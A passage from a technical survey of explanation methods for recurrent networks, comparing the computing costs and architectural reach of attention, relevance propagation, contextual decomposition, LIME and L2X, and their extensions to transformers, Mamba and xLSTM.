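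*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids this by using the model to define the correct answer. It changes part of the input, such as a stretch of time, and takes the resulting change in the model's output as that part's importance, so the answer reflects the model and not just the data. But occlusion computes nearly the same quantity, so this ground truth is likely to favor occlusion for the same reason that deletion tests do.

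*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compares five methods on intensive-care records, including RETAIN's attention and Dynamask's masks. A version of integrated gradients concentrated its scores on one or two measurements. RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time but stayed within a narrow range, and in one patient it rated nearly everything as important after the patient's condition changed. The study counts abrupt jumps in the scores as a fault because patients' measurements usually change gradually. This criterion judges plausibility, since a gated network can change its state abruptly even when its inputs don't.

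*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a single score for each input is the wrong kind of explanation for any model that works through time, including recurrent networks. It argues that explanations should show how a value at one time changed the effect of a value at another. It proposes judging them by whether they recover these dependencies, and argues that their design prevents standard attribution methods from doing this. The money bag and the "a" in "acb" illustrate this kind of dependency. Each determined whether a later input would count, and even a perfect set of single scores could show that both inputs mattered without showing how they were connected.

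## What each method costs to run

Attention weights require no computation beyond the prediction itself, while LIME may run the network thousands of times to explain the same prediction. Counting passes, where one pass is a run of the network over the whole text, is a convenient way to compare the methods. Almost any method is fast enough to explain a single disputed prediction, but the differences matter when someone wants an explanation for every text in a large collection.

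### One sentence of 40 words

The table shows the work that each method adds to making the prediction.

| Method | Scores for 40 words | Scores for all 820 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Nothing | Gives no phrase scores |
| REAT | Simple arithmetic | Simple arithmetic |
| Gradient times input, LRP | 1 backward pass | Sums of word scores |
| Occlusion | 40 passes | 820 passes |
| Contextual decomposition | 40 passes | 820 passes |
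| Integrated gradients | 64 to 256 forward and backward passes | Sums of word scores |
| LIME | 500 to 5,000 passes | Sums of word scores |
| L2X | 1 pass of the selector, after training | Gives no phrase scores |

A pass over 40 words takes 40 recurrent steps, one after another. Arras and colleagues put the cost of relevance propagation at about $2T$ steps for a text of $T$ words, including the prediction, and the cost of contextual decomposition at about $T^2$. That is 80 steps against 1,600 for 40 words, and 800 against 160,000 for 400 words. Scoring every phrase with contextual decomposition takes

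$$\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \cdot T$$

steps, or 32,800 for the 40-word sentence and about 2 million for a Yelp review of average length.

A careful programmer can reduce these numbers. In contextual decomposition, the phrase's part of the state is zero until the phrase begins, so the calculation can start at the phrase's first word, using the states the network has already computed. For the 40 single words, this roughly halves the work, to 820 steps. The passes also don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can run many at once. But each step takes longer than an ordinary one because the method divides every activation among its terms.

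REAT needs only the states and gates that the network computed while making its prediction. For an LSTM with 150 state coordinates, the size Du and colleagues used, the hidden states, forget gates and output gates for 40 words amount to 18,000 numbers. These are enough to compute all 820 phrase scores. This takes little computation because each phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, whereas the 820 runs of contextual decomposition also measure interactions.

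Du and colleagues use grammatical patterns to divide each sentence into noun and verb phrases, and score only those.

LIME runs the network once for each altered copy of the text. The user sets the number of copies, which doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. With 500 copies, LIME needs fewer passes through the network than occlusion on any text longer than 500 words, but it then has to estimate more weights than it has copies.

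*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports counts of arithmetic operations for LSTMs on three tasks. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), LIME took 33 times as many operations as a gradient score on sentence pairs of about 27 tokens, and 47 times as many on tweets. On movie reviews of about 835 tokens, the ratio was nearly 100,000. I would not rely on that figure, because the same table lists fewer operations for the gradient on the long reviews than on the short sentence pairs.

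### Times measured on recurrent networks

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) timed explanations of an LSTM that looks for security flaws in 50-token snippets of C and C++ code. The table gives seconds per snippet.

| Method | Ordinary processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| LRP | 0.029 | 0.011 |
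| LIME, fitting only | 0.030 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| KernelSHAP, fitting only | 5.0 | – |

LIME's time here matches relevance propagation's, but it covers only fitting the linear model, not creating the 500 altered copies or running the LSTM on them. If each run took a third as long as computing a gradient, which also needs a backward pass, the runs would add about 0.13 seconds and make LIME about five times slower than relevance propagation.

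Relevance propagation took 38 times as long as the gradient on the LSTM, although both need one forward and one backward pass. On the three non-recurrent networks in the same study, it was about as fast as the gradient or faster. Warnecke and colleagues used a software library for those networks but their own relevance propagation code for the LSTM, so the gap probably comes from the code rather than the method. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that DeepLIFT was slow in their experiments because their software had gradients built in but not DeepLIFT's backward pass.

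For time series, running time also depends on the number of variables at each step. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduces FIT, which trains a second network to generate plausible values for the measurements it removes. The table shows how many seconds FIT and other methods took to score every measurement in 200 series. Augmented occlusion is a version of occlusion designed to avoid unnatural inputs.

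| Method | Simulated data (100 steps, 3 variables) | Hospital records (48 steps, 27 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's attention | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Augmented occlusion | 76 | 190 |
| FIT | 101 | 353 |
| Integrated gradients | 295 | 126 |

The hospital records have about half as many steps as the simulated series but four times as many measurements. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were more than twice as fast on the hospital records, because a backward pass scores all the variables at once. The two methods that remove measurements were much slower. RETAIN was by far the fastest, but its weights explain only its own predictions.

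Tracking delayed effects requires further computation. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) scores each measurement by its effect on predictions over a window of later steps, and reports that running time grows in proportion to the window. The algorithm runs the network separately for each measurement, each position in the window and each of three random samples. For a patient with 28 hourly measurements over 48 hours and a window of 10, this takes 36,540 runs, not counting the training of the generator that supplies the samples.

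A method can also be fast because it does too little. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, timed KernelSHAP and several related methods on a bidirectional LSTM that forecasts the load on an electrical transformer from 128 time steps of seven variables. At the largest sampling budget, 50, KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds to explain each forecast. TimeSHAP, which scores whole time steps, took 2.0 seconds, and Kim and Park's method, which scores groups of related variables over stretches of time, took 0.47 seconds.

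But KernelSHAP had to estimate 896 scores from 50 samples, and it did worst on Kim and Park's deletion test, scoring 10.3 against 26.5 for the grouped method (higher is better). The time comparison may also be uneven. Kim and Park describe the budgets as matched, but according to their complexity analysis, the grouped method runs the network once per group for every unit of budget, and there were about 24 groups.

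### When a trained selector pays for itself

L2X costs a lot at the start and almost nothing afterward. If training costs $C$, the selector's own pass costs $s$, and another method costs $r$ per explanation, the selector becomes the cheaper choice after

$$n = \frac{C}{r - s}$$

explanations. For an example, suppose that there are 25,000 training texts, as in IMDB, and that training goes through them five times. Suppose also that the selector and the predictor each take as long to run as the original network, and that a backward pass costs as much as two forward ones. Each text then needs one pass of the original network to get its output, plus six passes' worth of work every time training goes through it:

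$$C = 25{,}000 \times (1 + 5 \times 6) = 775{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

With $s = 1$, the selector overtakes the other methods at very different points:

| Other method | Extra passes per explanation | Explanations before L2X is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 | 155 |
| Integrated gradients, 256 steps | 768 | 1,010 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 500 | 1,550 |
| Occlusion, 40 words | 40 | 19,900 |
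| LRP | 2 | 775,000 |
| REAT or attention | 0 | Never |

So a selector saves a lot of computing time compared with running LIME on thousands of texts, but it rarely saves any compared with relevance propagation. The assumptions behind these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. A small selector would reduce the computing time, while trying three different numbers of selected words would triple it. Developers who retrain the original network also have to retrain the selector.

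The measured times are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues explained 10,000 examples from each of four artificial datasets and found L2X much faster than LIME and KernelSHAP, even with its training time included. The networks were small and not recurrent, with only ten inputs. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports that explaining 2,163 heart recordings took 138 minutes with LIME and 143 with SHAP, but about a second with either of two trained explainers, REAL-X and FastSHAP. Those times exclude training, but the paper notes that the time saved often makes up for it. It also warns that a trained explainer can overfit or train badly, which makes its explanations worse.

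For time series, one alternative to a trained explainer is Dynamask, which took an average of 16 to 21 seconds to find the best mask for one artificial series, according to *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021). *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that training an explainer took 3 to 15 minutes for each split of a dataset. If those times carried over to the same data and hardware, training an explainer would start to save time after 9 to 57 series.

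### Work that the timings leave out

Attention weights are free only if the network already has an attention layer. Otherwise, the cost includes training a new network.

Relevance propagation requires someone to choose and code a rule for every type of layer. Mistakes are hard to spot because wrong scores can still look sensible and add up to the logit. Gradients need much less of this work.

LIME and KernelSHAP need little code but may need repeated runs. Warnecke and colleagues explained the same code snippets three times and compared the ten highest-ranked tokens from each run. On average, only 45% of the tokens matched between runs for LIME and 44% for KernelSHAP, while gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation gave identical results every time. Their LIME used 500 copies per snippet. More copies should help, but random error usually shrinks with the square root of the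 sample size, so halving it takes four times as many passes. Comparisons of computation between LIME and a deterministic method should therefore use the number of copies that gives stable rankings, which may be well above 500.

Checking a selector for hidden codes with EVAL-X, as Jethani and colleagues did, means training yet another network.

Attention takes the least computation of any explanation to produce, but checking it can take among the most. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that their study took about 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on a single graphics card. That is between 42 and 500 hours of computing across several datasets, and a developer with one network would need far fewer runs. Repeating their tests on one dataset would take 23 to 29 runs: one network with uniform weights, eight with different random starting points, 10 to 16 adversaries and four guided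 models. At their running times, this would take between four hours and two and a half days, and the result would apply only to that task and network design.

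## Which architectures each method can be applied to

LIME needs only a network's outputs, so it works on almost any architecture, although it is slow. Attention weights exist only in networks with an attention layer, where reading them takes no extra computation. Decomposition methods need the network's weights and internal values, plus a rule for every operation the network performs, so someone has to work out a new rule for each new operation.

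| Method | What it needs | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition, LRP | Weights, activations and a rule for every operation | Networks for which someone has written the rules |
| REAT | States, gates and class weights | GRUs exactly, LSTMs approximately |
| Attention weights | An attention layer | Networks built with one |
| Gradient scores | A backward pass | Any differentiable network |
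| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs for altered inputs | Any network |
| L2X | Outputs for a large collection of inputs | Any classifier |
| Rationale generator | Labeled data | Only the new pair of networks it trains |

Someone who can only send text to a company's model can use LIME or L2X, but not relevance propagation. LIME-style explanations get worse if the company returns only the predicted class and no probabilities, as Poerner and colleagues found on Yelp data.

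Gradient scores can be used with almost any architecture, because standard software can compute the gradients. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), which trains networks to imitate models of energy and climate policy, uses the same gradient-based estimate of Shapley values for an LSTM and a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines an LSTM with attention. The scores can vary with the background samples chosen as the baseline, so the paper presents the patterns it finds as suggestive.

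Some auxiliary models need access to the network's internals too. *X-RACE* (2026) explains an LSTM that estimates the condition of a wireless channel. It trains a second LSTM to set how much noise to add to each of the first LSTM's inputs and cell-state coordinates. Those that can tolerate the most noise are treated as irrelevant.

### GRUs and bidirectional networks

Murdoch and colleagues defined contextual decomposition only for LSTMs. The same idea fits a GRU, whose state is also a sum of products. Anyone adapting the method must also decide whether the 1 in the update gate's factor $1 - u_t$ counts as a bias, and how to split the product of the reset gate and the old state inside the $\tanh$.

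A bidirectional network needs no new rule. The output layer multiplies the forward and backward states by separate parts of $W_c$, so a phrase's score is the sum of its scores in the two directions:

$$W_c^{\text{forward}}\, \beta_T^{\text{forward}} + W_c^{\text{backward}}\, \beta_1^{\text{backward}}$$

Opposite scores in the two directions can cancel when summed. A phrase that scores 2 in one direction and −2 in the other gets a total of zero, even though it strongly affected both states.

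Relevance propagation is easier to extend because its rules apply to one layer at a time. Xiong and colleagues treat an LSTM cell as three layers and multiply the shares that pass between them. They can then score any set of neurons in the network. This also works when the LSTM is part of a larger system.

### Contextual decomposition meets attention

*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Wong and colleagues, 2021) extended contextual decomposition to a recurrent network with an attention layer. The network, called the SHA-RNN, passes text through an LSTM, then a layer with a single set of attention weights, then a feed-forward layer. It also uses layer normalization, which rescales a vector to have a fixed mean and spread.

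They needed new rules for layer normalization and for the softmax. If LN is the normalization and $\delta$ its learned constant, the phrase's part $\beta$ and the remainder $\gamma$ become

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta + \gamma) - \beta'$$

The softmax rule has the same form, with $\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$ and the remainder going to $\gamma'$.

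Both rules keep other words out of the phrase's part, but they can distort the size of the phrase's contribution. Suppose a phrase contributes (0.1, −0.1) to a vector and everything else contributes (−1.1, 1.1). The total is (−1, 1), and simple normalization leaves it unchanged. But normalizing the phrase's part separately turns (0.1, −0.1) into (1, −1), ten times its original size, so the rest has to be (−2, 2) to make up the total. A contribution ten times as large would also become (1, −1), so the normalization rule discards the contribution's size. Similarly, a phrase that contributes nothing to the attention scores still gets equal attention weights that sum to 1.

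Kersten and colleagues tested the method on language models trained on English and Dutch. For each sentence, they checked whether the subject contributed more to the correct form of the verb than to the incorrect one. The table shows some of the English results. "Correct verb" is the percentage of sentences in which the model gave the correct form a higher score, and "subject" is the percentage in which the subject contributed more to the correct form.

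| Sentence type | SHA-RNN, correct verb | SHA-RNN, subject | LSTM, correct verb | LSTM, subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| "The boys greet" | 99.3 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| "The boy at the cars greets" | 83.8 | 93.5 | 54.8 | 94.0 |
| "The boys at the car greet" | 82.5 | 8.8 | 93.3 | 54.6 |

The SHA-RNN almost always chose "greet" after "the boys", but in nearly nine out of ten cases the method scored "boys" as favoring "greets". In each of the ten types of English sentence with a plural subject, the subject's score favored the correct verb in at most 15.7% of cases. The figures for the Dutch SHA-RNN were higher, between 20.7% and 66.2%.

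This resembles the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in an LSTM. But the SHA-RNN predicted plural verbs well, and Kersten and colleagues don't determine the cause. The rule for layer normalization could be partly responsible, though it can't explain the plain LSTM's poor scores on "The boys greet". Kersten and colleagues conclude that contextual decomposition works on networks with attention. Their experiment shows that the method can produce scores for such a network, but gives little reason to trust those scores.

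### Transformers

Transformers replace recurrence with many layers of attention, and most normalize their vectors in every layer. Any version of contextual decomposition for transformers therefore depends heavily on its rule for handling normalization. Aliyah Hsu, Bin Yu and colleagues published such a version in 2024 and used it to find circuits, the small sets of attention heads and other components that carry out a particular task.

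Relevance propagation for transformers is already in practical use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to score how much a model for images and text relies on each token, and applies the scores while the model is answering. The rules are still changing, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025), for example, adds attribution to positions.

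### How Mamba makes its recurrence depend on the input

Recurrent networks have also returned in new forms. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists linear attention, RWKV, DeltaNet and state-space models such as Mamba. All compress the text into a state of fixed size, so processing the next token takes the same amount of work regardless of text length. Transformers store a representation of every earlier token, which makes them slower on long texts but better at recalling details.

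A state-space layer processes each coordinate of the token vectors, called a channel, separately. If $x_t$ is a channel's value at token $t$, the layer computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In older state-space models, $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ are the same at every token. Mamba computes them from the current token's whole vector $\hat x_t$, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, describe:

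$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(S_\Delta(\hat x_t)), \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t\, S_B(\hat x_t), \qquad C_t = S_C(\hat x_t)$$

$S_\Delta$, $S_B$ and $S_C$ are learned linear functions, and softplus keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive. Because $A$ is negative, $\bar A_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. A large step size makes the layer keep less of its old state and take in more of the current token. A step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the layer can skip an unimportant word.

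Mamba's recurrence parameters don't depend on the layer's previous state, unlike an LSTM's gates. This removes one source of the mixed terms in "not worth". In the first layer, the parameters at "worth" can't depend on a "not" from far back. They can still depend on the previous few tokens, because Mamba blends neighboring tokens with a short convolution before the recurrence. In later layers, they can also depend on a distant "not", because the vector at "worth" already contains information from earlier words.

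### Reading the recurrence as attention

Since the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} M_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\, \bar A_i \bar A_{i-1} \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\, \bar B_j$$

The output at token $i$ is thus a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones, as in attention. Ali and colleagues call the weights $M_{ij}$ hidden attention, though other papers use the term implicit attention.

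For example, take a channel with one state coordinate, and let $A = -1$, $S_B = 1$ and $C = 1$ at every token. If three tokens have step sizes of 0.5, 1 and 0.1, the values of $\bar A$ are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.90. The weights for the output at the third token are

$$M_{31} = 0.90 \times 0.37 \times 0.5 \approx 0.17, \qquad M_{32} = 0.90 \times 1 \approx 0.90, \qquad M_{33} = 0.1$$

They sum to 1.17 rather than 1, because Mamba does not apply a softmax. They can also be negative, since $S_B$ and $C$ can be. Otherwise the formula is very close to cell decomposition, which also takes what the network added at each word and multiplies it by the later forget gates.

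*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) found that gated linear recurrent networks trained on regression tasks learned an algorithm based on attention. LSTMs can implement attention too, but only with very specific weights. The formula for $M$ holds for every Mamba layer, whatever the layer has learned, so it doesn't show that a model has learned such an algorithm.

One difficulty is the number of matrices, since each channel has its own. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar transformer. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over all channels, add an identity matrix to account for the connection that carries each token past the layer, and multiply the results across layers. To explain a particular class, they also multiply the averaged weights by gradients. Averaging can hide influence, since weights of 0.9 and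 −0.9 in two channels cancel out. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which applies a vision Mamba to proteins, describes the large number of matrices as an advantage because they allow finer tracking of how tokens influence each other.

The recurrence is also only part of a Mamba layer. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the other parts. Tokens first pass through the convolution $K$ and an activation called the SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$. They then pass through the recurrence $M$, and a gate multiplies the result. In matrix form, the whole layer becomes

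$$y = G\, M\, Z\, K\, x$$

where $Z$ contains the $\sigma$ values from the activation and $G$ the gate values.

To test this on images, Zimerman and colleagues masked the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the classifier's average accuracy as the masking increased. With the class-specific method, the fuller matrices lowered this average from 16.6% to 11.4%, an improvement because masking the most important pixels should reduce accuracy quickly. When they masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, the fuller matrices raised the average from 39.6% to 51.3%. The gains on text were smaller, about 2% on one deletion-style measure and 10% or more on another.

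The explanations can also be used to separate objects from their background in images. With all components included, 79.6% of pixels were classified correctly. Leaving out the convolution reduced this to 70.0% and leaving out the gate to 75.1%, but leaving out the SiLU hardly changed it (79.3%). The same approach gives implicit attention matrices for Mamba-2, RWKV, RetNet, HGRN and the recurrent part of Griffin.

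### Where relevance propagation breaks in Mamba

*MambaLRP* starts from gradient times input, which equals a basic form of relevance propagation, and checks whether each component of Mamba conserves relevance. The relevance entering a component should equal the relevance leaving it, but three components violate this rule.

The SiLU is the simplest case. Gradient times input gives the input of a SiLU a relevance proportional to

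$$x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\,\sigma'(x)$$

but the output is only $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 and the relevance is 2.18, so about a quarter of the output's value appears from nowhere. The repair treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which removes the extra term.

In the recurrence, $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the gradient contains additional terms for how a token changes these parameters. The fix is to hold the parameters at the values they had during the prediction. This makes the recurrence linear, so relevance can be divided cleanly between the current token and the previous state.

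The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. With the other repairs in place, both are linear in it, so their product is quadratic and gradient times input counts it twice. For instance, if the two quantities are $3x$ and $2x$, the output at $x = 1$ is 6, but the gradient is 12. The repair treats half of the product as constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}}$$

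The method therefore combines two of the conventions that Arras and colleagues compared for LSTMs. It assigns all the relevance to the signal inside the recurrence and splits relevance in half at the gate. Assigning all the relevance to one factor at the gate would also conserve it, but this did worse in the experiments. Programmers can implement all three repairs by treating certain values as constants and then computing gradient times input, so an explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. Storing the activations and gradients takes more memory for long texts.

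The next table compares methods on a movie-review classifier with 1.4 billion parameters and on a vision Mamba. The researchers removed the most relevant inputs first, then repeated the test removing the least relevant first. The score is the difference in average logit between the two orders, and higher is better.

| Method | Movie reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.018 |
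| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 1.217 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.626 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 0.961 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.715 |

On a smaller movie-review model, the full method scored 1.978. The score fell to 1.943 without the SiLU repair, 1.721 without the gate repair and 0.577 without the recurrence repair. On images, leaving out the recurrence repair reduced the score from 4.715 to 0.144. The SiLU repair matters least, as Zimerman and colleagues also found for implicit attention.

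These are deletion tests, with their usual problems, but the gap between repaired and unrepaired relevance propagation is large, and it's hard to see why deletion tests would be so biased toward one version. The repairs also restore conservation almost completely, apart from the relevance that goes to bias terms. Conservation is weaker evidence, because REAT's scores add up even when its retention values are made up.

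In one application, a model had to find a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences. The passkey received the highest relevance, so the model was using the right part of the text. Checking only the answer could not have shown this, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Keeping contributions as vectors

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) follows each token's contribution through a Mamba layer as a vector and turns it into a score only at the end. The score measures the vector's length or how much the vector contributes to the layer's output, so opposite effects in different channels no longer cancel.

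The SiLU is again the obstacle. It comes after the convolution, so its input is a sum over several neighboring tokens, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1, the network computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) = 1.76$, while applying the SiLU to each contribution separately gives a total of only 1.46. LaTIM still applies it separately, because this gave a smaller error than the other approximations Pitorro and Treviso tried. They also trained a version of Mamba without this activation. The decomposition was then exact, and the model did equally well on its tasks.

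Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on copying a sequence, a task where each copied token should depend on the matching token in the original. They measured how well each method's scores separated the matching pairs from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Mamba, LaTIM scored up to 0.88, implicit attention 0.84 and MambaLRP only 0.40. On Mamba-2, LaTIM scored up to 0.98 and implicit attention 0.79. They did not test MambaLRP on Mamba-2 because its rules cover only the first version of Mamba, though its inventors expect the rules to carry over to other models with similar components.

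MambaLRP clearly beats implicit attention in one paper's deletion tests but loses to it just as clearly in another paper's copying task. Deletion tests measure how well a method ranks the inputs for one prediction, while the copying task measures whether it finds the right source for every copied token. Each paper's own method came first, and both papers compared it with the 2024 implicit attention of Ali and colleagues, without the improvements from the convolution and the gate.

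### Does implicit attention inherit the doubts about attention?

*MambaLRP* cites a 2019 criticism by Jain and Wallace and argues that explanations based on implicit attention inherit the known weaknesses of attention. Ali and colleagues cite the same criticism but reply that attention has still proved useful for explaining transformers.

Some of the doubts about attention weights also apply here. The weight $M_{ij}$ multiplies $x_j$, so even a large weight contributes almost nothing when $x_j$ is near zero. The weight can be negative, but its sign applies to one channel and doesn't show whether the token favors a class. Above the first layer, the vectors at each position already combine several tokens, which also made attention weights hard to interpret in bidirectional LSTMs. Multiplying the matrices across layers traces some of this mixing but leaves out what happens to the vectors between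 layers.

Implicit attention also has a weakness that resembles the money-bag problem. In the three-token example, the second token's step size of 1 made the layer forget most of what the first had contributed. With a step size of 0, the first token's weight would have been 0.45 instead of 0.17. The second token caused that drop, but it shows up only as a smaller weight for the first token. If the second token's own value in the channel were zero, it would seem to have had no effect. Relevance propagation with fixed parameters and LaTIM have the same weakness, because both treat the recurrence's weights as given.

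Implicit attention has one advantage over the attention weights in an LSTM classifier, which describe only the last average. The matrix that includes the convolution, activation and gate reproduces almost the whole computation of a layer. The large improvement from adding these components suggests that much of the earlier matrices' inaccuracy came from omitting them, and it shows how misleading a matrix can be when it describes only one part of a layer.

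In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) warns against equating visible weights with a faithful causal explanation. The warning applies at least as much to weights that researchers have to derive from a recurrence and then average over hundreds of channels. It seems reasonable to use implicit attention to find candidate tokens, then change those tokens and see whether the prediction changes.

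### xLSTM and hybrid models

The xLSTM extends the LSTM with two new kinds of cell, the sLSTM and the mLSTM, which pose different problems for explanation. According to *xLSTM* (2024), the sLSTM keeps the connections from one hidden state to the next, while the mLSTM drops them so that the network can process all tokens in parallel. Both use exponential gates, which can exceed 1, so a new input can outweigh what the cell already contains.

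The sLSTM's cell update has the same form as the LSTM's, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$, where $z_t$ is the new content. Its gates depend on the previous hidden state, so the update again contains terms that mix the contributions of different words, as in the "not worth" example. The LSTM rules for relevance propagation should mostly carry over if the gates are treated as constants. Contextual decomposition would need a new rule for dividing the exponential in the gates among the terms of its input.

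The mLSTM is closer to Mamba. It stores a matrix instead of a vector, and *AxLSTMs* (2024) describes it as storing pairs of keys and values that a later query can retrieve. In the notation of *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025), the update is

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

where $C_t$ is now the cell's memory. Expanding this over all steps and reading the memory with a query $q_T$ gives

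$$C_T^\top q_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} f_T f_{T-1} \cdots f_{j+1}\; i_j\, (k_j^\top q_T)\; v_j$$

The factor multiplying each value $v_j$ can serve as an implicit attention weight, apart from a normalizer that rescales the whole sum. It combines a transformer's matching of key and query with an LSTM's forgetting. This suggests that the methods for Mamba would transfer to xLSTM without much difficulty, but there doesn't yet seem to be a relevance-propagation or implicit-attention method designed for it.

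*Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) trains an xLSTM to forecast several time series while making its input weights sparse. The weights that remain indicate which series help to predict which others. They describe relationships across a whole dataset and can't explain a single forecast.

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, and Shen and colleagues report that some have over 100 billion parameters. LIME and gradient scores apply to these hybrids without new rules, if the user has the necessary access. With implicit attention, both kinds of layer produce matrices of token-to-token weights, which one could multiply together. But the weights in an attention layer are positive and sum to 1, while those from a recurrent layer can have any sign and size, so a simple product might give one kind of layer too much influence. Zimerman and colleagues avoid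 this problem for Griffin by covering only its recurrent block. Relevance propagation could pass through both kinds of layer using their separate rules. The SHA-RNN results are a reason to test any such combination on tasks with known answers.

### Comparing explanations across architectures

When each architecture has its own explanation method, it is hard to tell whether a difference between two heat maps comes from the networks or the methods. Ali and colleagues faced this problem when they compared a vision Mamba with a vision transformer. Mamba's performance dropped more than the transformer's when they masked the highest-ranked pixels, in two of three comparisons, and also when they masked the lowest-ranked pixels, in all three. The first result alone would suggest that Mamba's explanations were better, but they suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They warn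 against using such scores to call one model more explainable than another.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation maps with recordings of where people looked. The maps came from a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a vision Mamba, which classified birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. The Mamba maps agreed well with human gaze on the X-rays. On natural images, they could cover nearly the same regions as human gaze but have almost no correlation with how much people looked at each part.

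Stefani and colleagues explained Mamba with MambaLRP, the transformer with a different form of relevance propagation, and the convolutional network with three methods based on its last layer of image features, so the explanation method changed along with the architecture. They also discarded negative relevance, which affected only the Mamba maps because the other methods never produce it. They describe MambaLRP's gate rule as giving all relevance to one factor, but the original method splits it in half, so their maps may differ from those the original method would produce.

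The X-ray gaze recordings come from one radiologist, while the bird recordings come from 25 people with no training in identifying birds. Even a perfect match with human gaze would show only that an explanation is plausible.
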